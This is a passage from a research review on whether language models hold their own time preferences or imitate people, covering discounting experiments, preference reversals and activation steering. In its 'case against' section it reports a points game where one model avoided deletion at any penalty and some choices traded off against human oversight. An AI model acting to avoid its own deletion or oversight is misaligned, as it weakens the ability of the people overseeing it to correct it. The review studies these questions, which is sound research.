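Personas had the largest effects in the marshmallow tasks, and they also change answers about money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Kirby's questionnaire to two Qwen models with and without the persona of a heroin user and compared the results with Kirby's human data.

| Respondent | k without heroin use | k with heroin use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 1.6 |
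| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 1.6 |
| People | 0.013 | 0.025 | 1.9 |

The ratios are similar, but the questionnaire is too coarse for this to mean much. Each possible score is about 1.6 times the one below it, so changing a single answer out of 27 can raise k from 0.0016 to 0.0025.

The persona also did not make the models discount as steeply as the actual patients. Even when playing a heroin user, both models discounted less steeply than the ordinary people in the comparison group. They seem to have shifted their usual answers in the expected direction, which a model could do whether it had its own preference or was imitating.

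The second test, which searched for the amount at which each answer flipped, gave conflicting results. The persona raised Qwen3-4B's median k from 0.018 to 0.033 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.057 to 0.002. (The medians for Qwen3-8B cover only eight or nine of the 27 items.)

When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the persona made it more patient. It chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote, for example, "Delaying gratification might help me stay focused on my recovery." The model evidently took the prompt to describe someone who was doing well in treatment, which fits the explanation that it plays a character. Testers should read the reasoning as well as the score, because the same instruction can lead one model to play an impulsive character and another to play a self-disciplined one.

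Mazeika and colleagues measured how much a persona changes a model's answers to questions that aren't about time. They had Llama 3.3 70B rank policies while playing different American politicians. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The same model can therefore produce nearly unrelated rankings, so a ranking measured under one prompt may reflect the character the model is playing rather than its own preferences.

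### Adding a zero

Some changes in wording leave the payments the same. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) describes one example, the hidden-zero effect. Suppose people are indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. If the first option becomes "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", they tend to prefer the £120. Adding "£0 today" to the £120 option has no effect.

*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports the hidden-zero effect in language models too. The models also showed the magnitude effect (greater patience with larger amounts) and the sign effect (different discounting of gains and losses). A financial adviser should ignore the added zero, so these results count against the advice explanation, at least for the models tested.

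Unlike people, the models discounted exponentially rather than hyperbolically, and they did not show the decimal effect, in which people's patience changes when the amounts include odd cents. The researchers conclude that the models were not simply repeating published findings. The exponential discounting is better evidence for this than the missing decimal effect, because hyperbolic discounting is one of the best-known findings in the field. A model could easily have learned little about the decimal effect, which is obscure.

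The researchers suggest that the words themselves carry associations. In the models' numerical representations of words, large sums of money lie closer to words about delay and the future. A question about a large sum might therefore make the later option more likely, even if the model didn't weigh the money against the wait. The resulting choice would reflect neither a time preference nor an imitation of any particular person.

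The exponential curves conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o discounts hyperbolically. Either shape could come from imitation. Suppose the people in the training text all discount exponentially but fall into three equal groups, which give a reward one year away weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. A model that reproduced their average valuation would give a reward a weight of 0.70 at one year and 0.26 at five years. An exponential curve through 0.70 would fall to 0.17 at five years, so the model would look roughly hyperbolic.

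A model might instead reproduce the share of people who would wait. It would then be equally likely to wait or not whenever the middle group is indifferent. This gives weights of 0.70 and 0.17 and an exponential curve, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether a model is imitating people.

### Setting a deadline

Most questions about patience have no correct answer, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues created some that do by adding a deadline. In 960 investment prompts, models chose between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, the $20,000 was the correct choice because only it would arrive in time.

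Qwen3-4B chose the payment that would come too late 47% to 53% of the time. It chose by position, and the size of the later payment made almost no difference. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to use a simple two-way rule that stopped working at longer deadlines.

A high score shows that a model can take account of dates, but it is little evidence of the model's patience, because the deadline removes the trade-off. Qwen3-4B's low score is more informative. Without a deadline, its preference held steady when the options were swapped, but adding one sentence with a deadline made its answers depend on position. A tester who checked only for position bias, without the deadline, would have concluded that its preference was stable.

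Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model picks the same position whichever way the options are ordered, it is often expressing indifference between them rather than a lack of preferences. GPT-4o picked option A in either order when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. Counting "always A" as indifference also made the models' other choices easier to predict.

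Indifference doesn't explain Qwen3-4B's answers to the deadline questions. An indifferent chooser should start to prefer an option when it improves, but raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 had almost no effect. There was also no good reason to be indifferent, since the later payment would miss the deadline.

Many models in Tak and colleagues' tests did not respond to amounts and delays as expected, so they may also be answering ordinary questions about delay at random. These models have no stable discount rate to attribute to either a preference or imitation.

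### The case for coherent preferences

The strongest evidence for real preferences comes from a study of a much wider range of choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They then fitted a utility function, which scores each outcome so that the model tends to choose the higher-scoring one.

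A model without a consistent ranking would often have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If it chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all triples would be circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. A single set of scores also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little across seven languages, or when the questions had different option labels, misspellings or phrasings. Putting long stretches of unrelated code before the questions also had little effect. Larger models were more likely to name their highest-scoring option when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest did so more than 60% of the time.

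Mazeika and colleagues therefore argue that models do more than parrot opinions. If each answer were copied independently from some text, thousands of answers would be unlikely to fit a single ranking.

But a model that consistently imitated one sensible person would also have a consistent ranking. The researchers found that models' rankings become more alike as the models get larger, and they suggest overlapping training data as the cause. We would expect this similarity if the models had learned a widely shared point of view from the same text. It doesn't prove imitation, since people also acquire many of their preferences from those around them, but it means that a consistent ranking isn't enough to tell a stable preference from imitation.

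There is also much less evidence about time preferences than about preferences over outcomes in general. The researchers tested different languages and phrasings on the 500 outcomes, but not on the discount curves.

### The case against

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) reached a far more skeptical conclusion. They had eight models play a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. In five scenarios, picking 3 brought a penalty, such as deletion, human oversight or reduced computing power, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. In the sixth, picking 2 earned the model free time. Each model answered 50 times at each level.

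A model that cares about both points and the penalty should pick 3 less often as the penalty becomes more severe. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, 23 showed a statistically significant relationship, but the researchers counted only five, or 10.4%, as meaningfully coherent. In 26 combinations, they found no trade-off at all. (The paper's introduction gives the coherent share as 8.3%, which matches the four cases with a sharp threshold and leaves out the one with a gradual change.)

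A trade-off counted as coherent only if the share of answers picking 3 fell, without ever rising, as the penalty grew. With 50 answers per level, chance alone will often break this rule. If the true share falls from 60% to 55% between two levels, the observed share will still rise more than a quarter of the time, and the test has ten such steps. GPT-4o's answers about restrictions on its abilities varied by 90 percentage points across the scale, yet the researchers rated this trade-off as weak because the pattern was irregular.

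Not all of the 26 cases without a trade-off show incoherence. The prompt gave the model the goal of maximizing points, so a model that always picks 3 may just be following the instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 largely ignored every penalty except deletion, which it avoided at any severity above zero. The researchers interpret this as a specific safety mechanism, but a strong aversion to deletion would produce the same choices.

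The researchers also tested whether models avoided penalties only to keep earning points in later rounds. They added to the prompt that this was the final round, which removes that reason for caution. The models' choices did not change in the way a purely strategic player's would. This part of the experiment is the closest to time preference because it concerns how much future rounds matter, but it does not measure a trade-off between dates.

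Both studies tested GPT-4o, and its results suggest that their findings differ less than their conclusions. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, it ranked outcomes consistently. In the points game, it responded significantly to severity in all six scenarios, although Mikaelson and colleagues counted only one of the six as coherent. Much of the disagreement is about how regular a pattern has to be before it counts as a preference.

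### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A more direct test of coherence is to ask for the same preference in two ways. Psychologists also call it a preference reversal when the two answers conflict. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people often chose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then set a higher selling price on the gamble they had turned down.

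A 2026 experiment repeated this with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, using 25,920 calls in total. Each call was a separate conversation that asked for either a choice or a price. Let p be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and q the probability that the safer gamble gets the higher price. If the tester pairs a random choice with a random pair of prices, they disagree with probability

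p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

For example, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.35, the inconsistency rate is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59. Some of this could be noise, because a model that answered at random would have a rate of 0.5. However the answers are paired, the minimum disagreement is the difference between p and q, which is 0.45 here and zero for the random model.

In the main version of the experiment, the four models had an average inconsistency rate of 48.4% at their lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest. The minimum disagreement was 34.2% and 27.1% respectively, so noise explains only part of the inconsistency. Most of the contradictions went in the same direction as in people. Even at the highest settings, the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 25.4% of cases, and showed the opposite pattern in 5.3%.

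The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so they could generally compare gambles. They contradicted themselves mostly when one gamble offered a higher chance of winning and the other a larger prize. Choosing between gambles may draw attention to the chance of winning, while pricing them may draw attention to the size of the prize. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments.

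A similar conflict could arise between rewards at different dates. Nearly all measurements of discounting in language models use choices, but a tester could also ask how much money in a year would be worth the same as $100 today. If a model answers "$105" but chooses $100 today over $110 in a year, its answers are inconsistent, and its discount rate depends on the form of the question. Two tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues already suggest such a dependence. Both used choices, but the search for flip points gave a k many times higher than the questionnaire did.

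### Would people pass the same checks?

People would fail many of these checks. Researchers first found the hidden-zero effect and the conflict between choices and prices in people. In Halevy's experiment, only about half of the students made the same choice when the planned date arrived. Few people would have a time preference if it had to stay the same under every change of wording.

A person can answer a questionnaire as a heroin user would, but has a reason to drop the act if the experimenter will really pay out one of the choices. Economists often use real payments for this purpose. A language model has no use for the money, so researchers have no equivalent way to get it to stop playing a character and choose for itself.

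Another difference is that people's answers about money are related to how they behave elsewhere. Keller and colleagues cite evidence that more patient people behave in more future-oriented ways. Requiring a preference to predict other behavior is better than requiring perfect consistency, because it allows for some noise and some sensitivity to wording. A language model would meet this requirement if its discount rate for money predicted what it does in other tasks, such as choosing between a quick patch and a slower repair that prevents later faults.

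Mazeika and colleagues' open-ended questions are a step toward such a test, but they didn't measure patience. A good test would compare many models, since a single model could be patient in both tasks by coincidence. It would also keep the persona fixed, because a model playing a careful character might seem patient in both.

### When the difference matters

If the prompt never changes, a stable imitation of a preference produces the same behavior as a real one. Suppose a model that manages payments always waits when the return is above 5% a year. Its owner can rely on this whether the model has its own 5% threshold or is imitating a typical adviser from its training text.

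Changing the prompt can show whether a model has a stable preference or is imitating people. Suppose a model imitates speakers of whichever language a customer uses, and requires a return of 5% in one language and 20% in another. Two customers with identical finances, one writing in each language, ask whether to take $100 now or $112 in a year. The model tells the first to wait and the second to take the $100. A model with a stable preference of its own would give both customers the same advice, although it might be wrong for both.

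Good advice depends on the customer's situation. A customer who earns 4% on savings should wait for the $112, while one who pays 20% on a credit card should take the $100 and pay off debt. The models that Fish and colleagues checked nearly always chose correctly when the prompt stated an interest rate, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by supplying the rate instead of relying on the model's default patience.

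Survey researchers want a model to imitate people, so a strong preference of its own would get in the way. A researcher who wants to know how Hungarian students would answer needs a model whose patience changes with the persona by the right amount. The heroin-user results are discouraging because the models' patience changed in roughly the right proportion but remained far too high.

The difference between a stable preference and an imitation also matters to people who ask whether AI systems have interests of their own, and Mikaelson and colleagues ran their experiment because of that question. For people who ask this, a perfect imitation of a preference wouldn't be enough, even if no change of prompt could expose it.

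## Evidence from inside the model

When two explanations predict the same answers, researchers can still examine how a model produces those answers. Several teams have found internal signals that affect how language models choose between sooner and later rewards. These signals are evidence that the models aren't just answering at random. But they don't show whether a preference is the model's own, because a model playing an impatient person would need them too.

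### Reading, copying and adding activations

A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. It updates these numbers in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward component then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activations to score every possible next token.

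A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain certain information. The researcher collects activations for labeled examples, such as short-term and long-term answers, and finds the weighted sum that best separates them. If the same sum works on new examples, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests what the model uses to make its choice. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that get different answers, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how much the second answer changes. Suppose the model's score for the later reward, relative to the sooner one, is 3 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. If patching raises the second score to 1, that component accounts for half of the difference, since (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

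Steering changes the model's behavior directly. The researcher finds a direction in the activations, such as the average for long-term answers minus the average for short-term ones, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + α × direction,

where α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way.

### Layers 17 to 35

Rios-Sialer and colleagues applied all three methods to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that looked patient on Kirby's questionnaire but often chose payments that would arrive after a deadline. The model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, and 2,560 activations per token.

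Probes trained on pairs of answers without time words, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development", distinguished short-term from long-term answers with about 80% accuracy at layer 0 and 99.2% at layer 26. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 50%.

The model therefore represents whether an answer is short-term, but this doesn't show that it prefers either kind. The researchers supplied both answers and read the activations at the end of each one, so the model never made a choice. Patient and impatient people would both recognize firefighting as the short-term option.

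The patching experiment did involve choices, using 71 pairs of investment prompts that led to different answers. Replacing the attention output of layer 24 with its counterpart from the other prompt removed about 56% of the difference between the answers, more than replacing any other single component. Attention in layer 21 and the feed-forward components in layers 31 and 35 had the next largest effects. Two analyses that estimate the effects of patching from gradients also identified attention in layer 24 as important. The methods agreed on layers 17 to 35, though that range is more than half of the model.

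Most of these results concern deadlines rather than patience. In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit by a stated time, and the two times differed. The copied activations therefore mostly carried information about how to follow an instruction. Only ten pairs had no deadline in either prompt. In those, the effect was concentrated in attention at layers 21 and 22, and the feed-forward components did very little. This sample is small, but it bears most directly on the model's default patience.

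Layer 24 may also have a more general role. In another test, the model classified goals as short-term or long-term, such as cooking a family dinner or becoming a top chef. Although this task involves no trade-off, attention in layer 24 again had the largest effect of any attention layer after the first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that layer 24 may be where the model reads out a decision. Patching on a question unrelated to time, such as which of two animals is heavier, would help test this.

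Probes can also read information unrelated to time preference in the same layers, so this part of the network isn't reserved for it. Probes trained on the model's activations as it processed chains of arithmetic, some with mistakes, could detect whether a chain contained an error so far. Their accuracy peaked at 95.3% around layer 25 and stayed above 90% from layer 19 onward. The directions for errors and for time were close to perpendicular, so the model seems to represent the two separately.

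A single prominent layer may also be a feature of small models. Across nine Qwen3 models, the most important attention layers were always 60% to 70% of the way through the network. Copying the best one restored about 90% of the difference between answers in the smallest models, but only 18% to 30% in those with 4 to 14 billion parameters. (The figures for the smallest models are less reliable, because those models barely distinguished the two prompts to begin with.)

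### From a deadline to a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also mapped the activations for 4,588 investment prompts, with deadlines from one second to five centuries or no deadline. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The deadlines lay in order along a curved path. The direction of the path changed from one part of the prompt to another and settled only at the end of the user's turn.

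The activations at the marker that ends the user's turn were ordered by deadline, but prompts where the model chose the sooner option overlapped with those where it chose the later one. Three tokens later, at the word "assistant" that opens the reply, the two groups had separated. The researchers conclude that attention, mainly in layers 18 to 24, turns the deadline into a choice over these three tokens.

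Some of the separation must have another cause, because the groups are already apart in the early layers at the word "assistant", and even at layer 0 one token later. An early layer can use only the output of the layers before it, so it can't contain a result that the model computes in layers 18 to 24. The early separation must come from some feature of the prompt that tends to go with each choice, such as the deadline or the amounts. A researcher may therefore be able to predict the choice from the activations before the model has computed it.

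### Making a model more patient

Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered the model by adding the direction their probe had found at layer 26 at different layers. Without steering, the model's odds of giving the long-term answer on held-out questions were about 1.2 to 1. Adding the direction at layer 22 with a strength of 50 raised the odds 3.4-fold, to about 4 to 1. Steering also changed the model's open-ended advice on how a team should handle a major challenge. The advice emphasized resilience and shared vision when the model was steered toward the long term, and immediate communication and deadlines when it was steered toward the short term. At a strength of 60, the model's output became incoherent.

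Unlike the steering tests above, *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) tested choices between money now and money later, using the larger Qwen3-32B. Mráz and Shenk took the average activations for long-term answers to 400 questions and subtracted the average for short-term answers. They then added this direction while the model advised a user whether to take one amount now or another amount later. The later amount was 1 to 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years. Each steering condition had 768 questions.

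The table shows the results for the strongest steering at layer 40. The middle column gives the indifference point as a multiple of the immediate amount, averaged over all delays.

| Steering | Multiple needed to wait | Share of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Toward short-term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Toward long-term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

To choose an amount delayed by ten years over an immediate one, the model needed over 56 times as much when steered toward the short term as when steered toward the long term. The true ratio may be higher, because the model steered toward the short term still chose the immediate amount when the delayed amount was 100 times as large, the maximum tested.

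Mráz and Shenk also tried random directions of the same size, because pushing the activations hard in any direction might disturb a model's choices. At the strongest setting, the ratio between the multiples for opposite pushes was 0.39 to 1.69 with random directions, depending on the layer, and 4.55 to 14.46 with the learned one. The learned direction's effect therefore isn't explained by the size of the push alone.

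It is less clear that the direction represents patience. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so the steering may have changed the general style of the advice. Most of the change in the required multiple came at long delays, which favors a change in the discount rate. Under the hyperbolic formula, raising k from 0.001 to 0.01 per day raises the multiple needed for a one-day wait only from 1.001 to 1.01, but raises the multiple for ten years from 4.65 to 37.5. If steering had only made the model more inclined to say "later", we would expect the multiple to change by a similar factor at every delay. However, the test couldn't register multiples below 1, so it may have missed some of the effect at short delays.

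Mráz and Shenk also tested the same direction on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which models plan multi-day trips under a budget and other constraints. Moderate steering toward the long term increased the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed, but the strongest steering reduced it, as did steering toward the short term. The strongest steering changed the activations by more than a third of their normal size. The researchers didn't compare steering with a simple instruction to think long-term, which might have had the same effect.

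As in several studies described earlier, every money question offered the smaller amount immediately, so the experiment can't show whether steering affects preference reversals.

### Reading and steering work best in different layers

In Qwen3-4B, reading worked best at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. One likely reason is that layer 26 holds a clear record of something the model has already used, so changing that record would have little effect on the answer.

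The pattern was different in Qwen3-32B. The learned direction separated answers best at layer 24 when they contained time words and at layer 32 when they didn't, but steering at layer 44 had the largest effect on choices between written answers. When Mráz and Shenk repeated the money questions with some randomness in the model's output, steering had a larger effect at layer 32 than at layer 44. The ratio between the multiples for steering in opposite directions was about 14 at layer 32 and 4 at layer 44, the lowest of the seven layers they tried.

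The best layer for steering a model's time preference can come before or after the best layer for reading it, and the order depends on the task even within one model. This makes it hard to identify any one layer as the place where a model stores that preference.

### Risk and patience

A signal about something other than time can change a model's patience. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen used prompts that elicited cautious and risk-seeking answers to find a direction for attitudes to risk in several models. Steering toward risk seeking lowered the models' implied discount rates, and steering toward risk aversion raised them. Steering had only a weak effect on how the models divided money with another person, and that effect varied by model.

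Leng and Nguyen note that risk-averse people tend to be more patient, so the models showed the opposite link. They nevertheless wrote in their 2025 title that the link "Mirrors Human Biases". Leng (2026) dropped those words from the title of a talk and suggested in it that risk and patience are connected differently in models than in people.

The comparison with people isn't quite equivalent, because the human correlation comes from comparing people who also differ in many other ways, while the steering experiment changes one model's attitude to risk. Changing one person's attitude to risk in the same way might also make them less patient, because a delayed payment may never arrive.

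Suppose a model treats a payment due in a year as 90% likely to arrive, and has no other reason to prefer money now. If it is risk-neutral, it needs 100/0.9 = $111 in a year to give up $100 today. If it is risk-averse and values money by its square root, it needs an amount x for which 0.9√x = √100, or $123. If it is risk-seeking and values money by its square, it needs only $105. The implied yearly discount rate ranges from 5% to 23%, although the model's attitude to delay is the same in all three cases.

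A tester could separate risk from patience by repeating the steering with prompts that describe both payments as certain. If the steering no longer changes the discount rate, the link between risk and patience came from doubts about payment. If it still does, the two attitudes probably share part of their representation.

### Whose preference is it?

The steering results are strong evidence that these models do not choose at random. Qwen3-32B's answers about money depend on a signal that also represents short-term and long-term answers, and changing that signal changes how much money it takes for the model to choose waiting.

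The other explanations from the previous section also predict a signal of this kind. To play an impatient person, a model must work out which reward comes sooner and how much that person would give up to avoid waiting. To give financial advice, it must compare the bonus with the delay. Even if a probe predicted every choice, at a layer where steering also changed the model's choices, it could be detecting the preference of whichever character the model was playing.

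One way to separate the explanations is to learn a direction from the model's default choices and test it on other personas. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this for choices between tasks, such as solving a math problem or writing a story. They trained a probe on the choices Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, made with no persona, then applied it while the model played a mathematician, a slacker, an evil character and others.

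The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's preferences, even though those preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default ones. A probe that tracked only the default preferences should have predicted the evil character's choices slightly worse than chance. Steering one task up along the direction and the other down also moved the chance of choosing the first from about 5% to 95%, averaged over six personas. The model therefore uses some of the same mechanisms for its default choices and for those of a character it is playing.

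People presumably also use their ordinary ability to weigh options when they imagine someone else's choice, so shared machinery doesn't rule out the model having a preference of its own. If every persona shared that underlying preference, probes trained on different personas might all lean toward it. Gilg and colleagues didn't find this. Each probe leaned mostly toward the persona it was trained on, and the default assistant had no more influence than several of the others.

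The results were weaker when the persona came from fine-tuning. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe trained on the default assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and a probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of 0.05 with the default assistant's preferences. But in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the original model predicted the preferences of all eleven fine-tuned characters better than the original model's own preferences did. Steering had no comparable effect in the large Qwen model, so the findings for Gemma may not hold in larger models.

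The same comparison for time preference would use choices about delayed money. It could also help explain why the Qwen models, when playing heroin users, still discounted delayed rewards much less than actual patients did. A probe might show that the middle layers represent steep discounting and that later layers shift the output back toward the model's usual answer. This would suggest that the model's default preference persists despite the persona. If no layer represents steep discounting, the model may lack an accurate representation of how heroin users choose.

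A second comparison would follow one model through training. If a direction the model learned before being tuned as an assistant still predicts and steers its choices about money afterward, the model acquired that mechanism from human text. Researchers could then measure whether the tuning changed the model's usual level of patience, and whether that change persists when the model plays other people. A change that persisted across personas would be better evidence of a preference belonging to the model than one that appeared only in the assistant role, which would look like part of that character.
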